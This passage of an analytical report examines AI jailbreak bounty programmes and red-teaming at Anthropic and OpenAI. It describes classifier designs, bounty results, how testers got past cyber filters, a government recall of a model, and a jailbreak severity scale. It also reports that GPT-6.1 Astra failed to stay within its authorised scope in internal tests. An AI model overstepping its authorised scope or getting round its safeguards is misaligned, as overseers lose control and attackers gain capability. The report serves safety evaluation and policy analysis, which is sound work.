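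For the last two versions, Anthropic also replaced four of the contest's eight questions and raised the top reward to $35,000. It added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the detail an unguarded model would give, and reduced the rewards for attacks that worked on only some of the questions. These changes focus effort on the threat Anthropic fears most, but give participants less reason to report partial jailbreaks.

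Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest filters. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and nobody got all eight questions answered at half detail. By the rule of three, finding no complete success in that time is still compatible with a rate of about one every 580 hours. Anthropic announced that no universal jailbreak had yet been discovered. However, a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions. The high-risk vulnerability could well qualify under that definition, since red-teamers used it to get at least six of the eight questions answered.

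Anthropic reported an 87% drop in wrongful refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the higher figure comes from the research version of February 2025. The newest filters wrongly refuse about a third less often than the separate filters in the first row, and slightly more often than the two versions in between.

The first row may also supply missing results from the bounty before Claude Opus 4, whose participants attacked the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, behind filters of the same design. Four of the row's 13 high-risk attacks got all eight questions answered at half detail, and their finders reported taking 27 hours on average. In May 2025 a spokesperson mentioned only one universal jailbreak. If the row includes that bounty, either Anthropic used a stricter definition at the time, or some of the four came from other testing. The 27-hour average is also well below the 50 hours that Anthropic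 then expected a high-quality universal jailbreak to take, although half-detail answers are easier to get.

### From reported attacks to new filters

The switch to exchange classifiers is the best-documented case of jailbreak discoveries changing a later model's safeguards. Testers found two weaknesses in one generation of filters, and Anthropic designed the next to fix them. Cunningham and colleagues credit "additional adversarial testing" for finding the weaknesses, without naming the bounty. They thank HackerOne and the red-teamers for making the robustness analysis possible, and UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions. The bounty was very likely one source of these findings, but perhaps not the only one.

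The paper also suggests that attacks feed into the filters, so a participant who fails to win a prize can still influence the next version. To evaluate the probes, the researchers used about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose attacks had never been used as training data. This implies that Anthropic had trained filters on other red-teamers' attacks. Anthropic also used results on these exchanges to compare ways of combining probes and filters.

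OpenAI described something similar in *Path to Astra*, a post about preparing for GPT-6 Astra. For the earlier GPT-5.6, it extended its filters to cover more universal jailbreaks, but it had found those jailbreaks through automated red-teaming and did not mention its bounty.

### OpenAI's bounty on GPT-5.5

OpenAI opened applications for its next biological bounty on 23 April 2026, the day it launched GPT-5.5. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. OpenAI could admit more groups during testing.

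The company again offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got every question answered without triggering moderation, but it made the test less strict by cutting the questions from ten to five. A prompt that works on each question 90% of the time, independently of the others, passes all five 59% of the time, compared with 35% for all ten. The change is an improvement because fewer dangerous prompts fail the test.

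OpenAI restricted the bounty to GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, its desktop application for programming. Reports are easier to reproduce with only one product in scope. The restriction also excludes any flaw that exists only in ChatGPT, where far more people might come across it.

### The permanent Bio Bounty Program

OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a continuing private programme for its frontier models on 9 July 2026, the day it released GPT-5.6 to the public. It doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 for both models. GPT-5.5 remained in scope until 27 July, as planned, and GPT-5.6 has been in scope since the announcement. Earlier applicants did not need to reapply. New applicants can apply at any time and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

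The higher reward for GPT-5.5 is weak evidence about what participants had found in the first ten weeks. The original rules paid only the first finder, so doubling a prize that somebody had already won would have made little sense. Either nobody had won it by 9 July, or OpenAI had decided to pay more than one person. The announcement is consistent with both explanations, because it no longer mentions a first finder but does not promise to pay every finder. OpenAI does not appear to have published any results from the three months of testing.

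The reward is still modest compared with those in OpenAI's software security programme. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reported in November that an exceptional critical software flaw can earn $100,000 before bonuses. OpenAI also introduced a loyalty scheme and planned short campaigns that pay researchers extra for testing newly launched features. The November changes don't cover biological jailbreaks, but similar campaigns would suit a permanent jailbreak bounty, where participants might otherwise lose interest between launches.

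### Whether GPT-6 Astra came into scope

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. It treated all three as having High capability in biology. OpenAI has not publicly announced that it added any of them to the bounty, although Astra would be an obvious candidate because the July announcement covered frontier models from GPT-5.6 "and going forward". OpenAI said it would communicate changes in scope to its researchers. At the end of October, its public description of the programme still named no GPT-6 model.

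| Model | Launch | Start of bounty testing | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 16 September 2025 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Not announced by late October | Unknown |

The delay had shrunk to nothing by July 2026. Participants may have begun attacking Astra on its launch day too, but outsiders cannot tell.

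OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests run before the launch but does not list the bounty among them. OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks automatically, and one measured part of this effort used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips. SecureBio tested the biological safeguards with a set of harmful and harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model OpenAI used for comparison. Astra answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol.

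Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra and received feedback on which safeguard layer blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that both unlocked forbidden content and left the model capable enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. The card explains in detail how OpenAI measured the capability lost to jailbreaks for cyberattacks, but not for biology, so the result is harder to interpret for biology.

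Bounty findings could still have affected the launch indirectly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company tested Astra against jailbreaks found in previous testing periods. The GPT-5.5 bounty ended 38 days before Astra's launch, so there was time to include what participants had reported. OpenAI found no material decline on the old jailbreaks it tested, but did not disclose whether any came from the bounty.

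Astra was also better trained to refuse jailbreaks. Without any filters, it refused 97.3% of a set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. The gap exaggerates the difference in ordinary use, since OpenAI had generated the prompts to beat earlier GPT models. But half of them came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

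### A launch without a closing date

A permanent bounty programme has no closing date after which a company can schedule its launch decision, so the company has to choose its own cut-off. It could, for example, require a certain number of hours of attacks on a fixed version of the filters. But each substantial repair would restart the count, so the programme may collect many thousands of hours of attacks without testing any one version for long enough.

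A permanent programme accumulates known attacks, which suggests a simpler rule that no model goes on sale while any previously reported universal jailbreak still works on it. A company could check this in the days before a launch without recruiting anyone. OpenAI has tested Astra against old jailbreaks, but it has not published a commitment to delay a release if a model fails such a test. The rule would not catch new methods, so somebody would still have to attack the new model before launch.

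### Bounties in the 2026 policies

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This replaced rules under which the company was to consider the state of the bounty before deploying a novel model. The bounty rules it published in March still refer to ASL-3 protections. None of their four aims is to decide whether a model may be released, and Anthropic does not link any particular result to a delay.

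OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed bounty results only as an example of evidence a company might use. For Astra, OpenAI wrote an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The public summary leaves out details that might help attackers, so the internal report may well discuss the bounty. Even if it does, OpenAI has not told outsiders what bounty result would have stopped Astra's release.

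## Claude Fable 5 and other releases changed by test findings, April to December 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws on its own, so Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before offering such abilities to the public.

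On 9 June Anthropic announced that its safeguards were ready and released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra filters. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those filters removed and went only to vetted partners. Three days later the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew both versions.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to Glasswing partners |
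| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrows Fable 5's biology filter |

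In Anthropic's own apps, when one of Fable 5's new filters detects a request about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead and the user gets a notice. Because wrongly flagged users still get a decent answer, Anthropic could make the filters strict enough to flag many more harmless requests than it would otherwise have tolerated.

### A bounty that tested only cybersecurity

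Anthropic wrote in its launch post that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. The claim appears under cybersecurity, the only area the bounty covered. According to the system card, testers had to get the model to complete realistic offensive tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw, writing ransomware or taking over a target system. The result therefore provides no evidence about Fable 5's biology filters. For biology, Anthropic pointed to its standing bounty, which normally covers a model only after release.

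Most of the 1,000 hours also went into attacking a model other than Fable 5. Anthropic and Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming contests, ran a public contest on Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar filters. By 5 June, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at roughly 1,000 hours of work. That averages one attempt every 36 seconds, so most attempts must have been short unless people ran many at once. Participants found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single task. Both tasks were among the simpler ones with legitimate uses.

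Vetted participants attacked Fable 5 itself in a smaller private contest. None of their 2,000 submissions succeeded. Anthropic found that the contest was very difficult for participants, so it continued the contest as hourly paid work to keep them interested.

By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak is compatible with a true rate of one every 330 hours or so. Anthropic also acknowledged that participants faced limits that real attackers do not. Participants could not connect their own software to the model, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a filter blocked it.

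Specialists got further in much less time. UK AISI found a jailbreak for the final version of the cyber filters within a few hours, which got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long attack. They were still working on it when Anthropic released the model. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent five days adapting an older jailbreak to the launch version of the filters and used it to get Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

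Another partner reported that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single questions, even when they were combined with 30 public jailbreak techniques. UK AISI did succeed on single questions, which shows that a test with known techniques can reveal little about a skilled attacker who invents a new one.

Anthropic wrote in the system card that it expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which is the closest it came to setting a pass mark. UK AISI's first success took hours, but it involved single questions, and Anthropic cared most about long attacks. The filters had held against those for about two days, though the testers were making progress. A stricter company might have waited for UK AISI to finish testing.

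### How far safeguards decided the release date

Fable 5 is probably the best documented case of a company delaying a model's public release until its safeguards improved. When Anthropic limited access in April, it said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. The public waited nine weeks. In the last month of that wait, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. With Claude Opus 4, by contrast, it had announced a conference for launch day before it opened the bounty.

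But Anthropic had not said in April how strong the safeguards needed to be, and it alone decided when they were ready. The model it released in June was also newer than the one it had held back, and cost less than half as much to use. Anthropic planned to introduce the model to subscribers in stages because it was short of computing capacity, which may have been another reason to wait.

The bounty's influence is harder to establish. It gave Anthropic evidence for its claim that the safeguards were ready, but Anthropic went ahead with the launch even though UK AISI's test was unfinished and less reassuring. Outsiders can't tell whether a universal jailbreak from the bounty would have delayed the 9 June launch or, as apparently happened with Opus 4, led to a quick repair.

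### The biology filter at launch

Tests of the model's biological abilities also changed the release, although nobody had reported a jailbreak in that domain. Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger. At the lower level, CB-1, which is close to the threshold in its 2025 policy, a model can help novices with known weapons. At the higher level, CB-2, a model can replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

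Anthropic (2026) treated the new model as CB-1, as it had earlier ones, and concluded that it fell short of CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than before. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, expert testers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and often went along with plans whose flaws it had already detected.

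Anthropic's earlier filters blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company was no longer sure this was enough, partly because it now worried about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research. Such a group might need only a few answers, each of which could look like ordinary science, so a narrow filter could miss them even if it had no known universal jailbreak.

The company therefore kept its existing filters and added a very broad one, which sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The biology results changed what Anthropic released but not when. Anthropic had the same option with Opus 4 in 2025.

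The broad filter annoyed people who asked harmless questions, including patients who wanted help with a lab result. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution to describe permitted topics in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the filter and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions.

On 7 August Anthropic announced that the new version had reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now answer far more questions about symptoms, clinical work and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research, and said it would give vetted researchers access by other routes.

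Anthropic published no jailbreak results for the narrower filter. Such results would have been useful because an attacker has more ways to disguise a request when the filter lets more biology through. Anthropic already had the broad filter in place and no launch date to meet, so it could have run a biology bounty on the narrower one before switching.

### The recall

Fable 5 came off the market because of a finding by Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around the new model's cyber safeguards and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber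 abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

Politico's source gave a different account of how the subject came up, saying that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Either way, the report reached the government outside the bounty, and there was no agreed procedure for judging it.

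On 12 June officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials, and argued that they had misunderstood the problem. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

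The order barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States, so the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it blocked access for everyone.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

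The order did not describe the security concern in detail. According to Fortune (2026), officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chairs a presidential science council, wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Fortune reports that he also claimed the administration issued the order reluctantly and hoped Fable 5 would soon return.

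Officials may have had another reason to act quickly. Semafor reported that they suspected a group linked to China had already used the same method, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. That would explain their haste better than Amazon's report does. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company.

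Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the recall.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling models over findings like this would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent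 process set out in law.

Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, agreed with Anthropic. The Decoder reports that she called the government's response wildly disproportionate and did not consider the technique a jailbreak, because defenders use it to secure their own code.

Anthropic later tested the claim about other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do this too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

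On this evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers very little that they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it named the models, and the government and Amazon had both reviewed the evidence with Anthropic. If so many models can do the same thing, the finding is a reason to worry about all of them, as Jassy apparently did, rather than to recall only one. The government's case would be stronger with evidence that someone had used the method for a serious attack, but it published none.

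Still, a filter did fail, because Anthropic intends Fable 5 to block writing exploits, even though it allows much of the work of finding and repairing flaws. People had also got past the filters on some simpler tasks in the public contest before launch.

Amazon's technique was very unlikely to surface through the bounty, which rewarded people for completing attacks, because Amazon's researchers had asked for help with repairs. Their method was also not universal and did not concern biology. The US government had helped red-team the safeguards in the weeks before launch and could have raised concerns then.

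### Repair and return

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure does not show how well the filter would stop a modified version of the technique. The filter also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic could pass almost all biology questions to a weaker model and still have a useful product, but doing the same with coding requests would have removed one of the main reasons to buy Fable 5.

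CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, its assessment weakens the case for the recall.

The government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had estimated in 2025 that it could often adjust its filters within one to ten days. This repair was not necessarily harder than usual, because the company also had to review the evidence with officials and persuade them to let the model back. In the meantime, the government allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

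Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to work with the testers. It also opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and began setting up a team to monitor its reporting channels around the clock. These changes make it more likely that another finding like Amazon's would come before a launch, when Anthropic could delay the release, which is much less disruptive than recalling a model.

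### A scale for jailbreak severity

The government and Anthropic had disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, with no common standard to settle it. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
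|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can do the same with existing tools | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The method works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

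The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff may raise the result, for example if a flaw would take a long time to fix or a narrow method had revealed a dangerous weakness in widely used software, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and scoring stops.

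Amazon's finding would probably have been rated CJS-0 under this rule, because other models could do the same. That suits Anthropic, which drafted the scale while defending itself over this jailbreak. But Amazon is also helping to develop the scale, and comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is reasonable when attackers can use those tools instead.

The comparison also means that a jailbreak's score can fall even when the world is no safer. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Such a jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else knew of the flaw, but today its capability gain would be zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The lower score makes sense in this case because defenders have had years to repair the flaw. But the score would also fall if a competitor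 released a model with weak safeguards and equally dangerous abilities.

This problem would be worse in biology, which the scale does not cover. Software companies can repair a flaw once they know about it, but no comparably quick fix exists for a population exposed to a new pathogen. A biological version of the scale would need to measure danger against a fixed baseline, as OpenAI did in its Preparedness Framework by comparing models with the tools available in 2021.

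The scale improves on simply sorting jailbreaks into universal and non-universal. Breadth is only one of its criteria, so a narrow jailbreak can still score high if it gives experts something new and is easy to use.

Under the discoverability criterion, a method scores lower if a bounty participant reports it in confidence than if someone posts it on a public forum. This fits Anthropic's earlier reasoning that a private report is mostly good news. But Anthropic can't know whether someone else has found the same method and not disclosed it, so a confidential report should lower the score only modestly.

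Anthropic has not said which severity level would delay a launch or force it to withdraw a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it promised only to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That wording suggests the scale had begun to influence how it judges a launch. But it leaves open whether anyone had found a jailbreak at the next level down, and whether such a finding would have affected the launch.

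### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In September, Reuters (2026) relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This was an alignment problem, meaning that the model behaved in ways its developer did not want. A jailbreak bounty instead tests what a determined user can make a model do. A company can often block a reported jailbreak by retraining a filter, without changing the model. If a model oversteps its instructions during ordinary work, however, there may be no particular kind of request to block, and the company may have to retrain the model. This makes postponing the release a more natural response than it would be to a single jailbreak.

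The case shows that OpenAI was willing to give up a planned release because of a test result. But the tests were internal and the news came through the press, so it is hard to say how bad the results were or whether OpenAI had decided beforehand what would count as failure. The case is also no evidence that a bad result in the biology bounty would have had the same effect.

### Who stopped the releases, and at what cost

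None of these decisions followed from a bounty finding, and only the recall involved a jailbreak:

| Case | Finding | Who made the decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Much greater ability to exploit software flaws | Anthropic | No general release |
| Fable 5's biology filter | Abilities close to the CB-2 threshold | Anthropic | Release with most biology blocked |
| Fable 5's recall | A narrow cyber jailbreak | US government | No access for 19 days |
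| GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to stay reliably within authorised scope | OpenAI | October release shelved |

In each case, someone had the power to stop or restrict a release and was willing to use it. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI also had that power in 2025, but the bounties never seriously tested whether they would use it.

The companies could also limit the cost of caution. Anthropic could give Mythos Preview to selected partners and sell Fable 5 for everything except biology. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra on sale when it shelved the next version. The government needed no such alternative, because Anthropic and its customers bore most of the cost of the recall. The government was therefore a more independent judge than a company assessing its own product, but officials also had less reason to check whether the jailbreak was serious.

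No one had published a pass mark for any of the four decisions. Executives could therefore accept almost any bounty result in 2025, and officials could recall a model in June 2026 over a jailbreak that, on the public evidence, gave attackers almost nothing new. With earlier government testing, such disagreements should arise before a launch, but Anthropic and the government will still need to agree on which findings justify stopping one.
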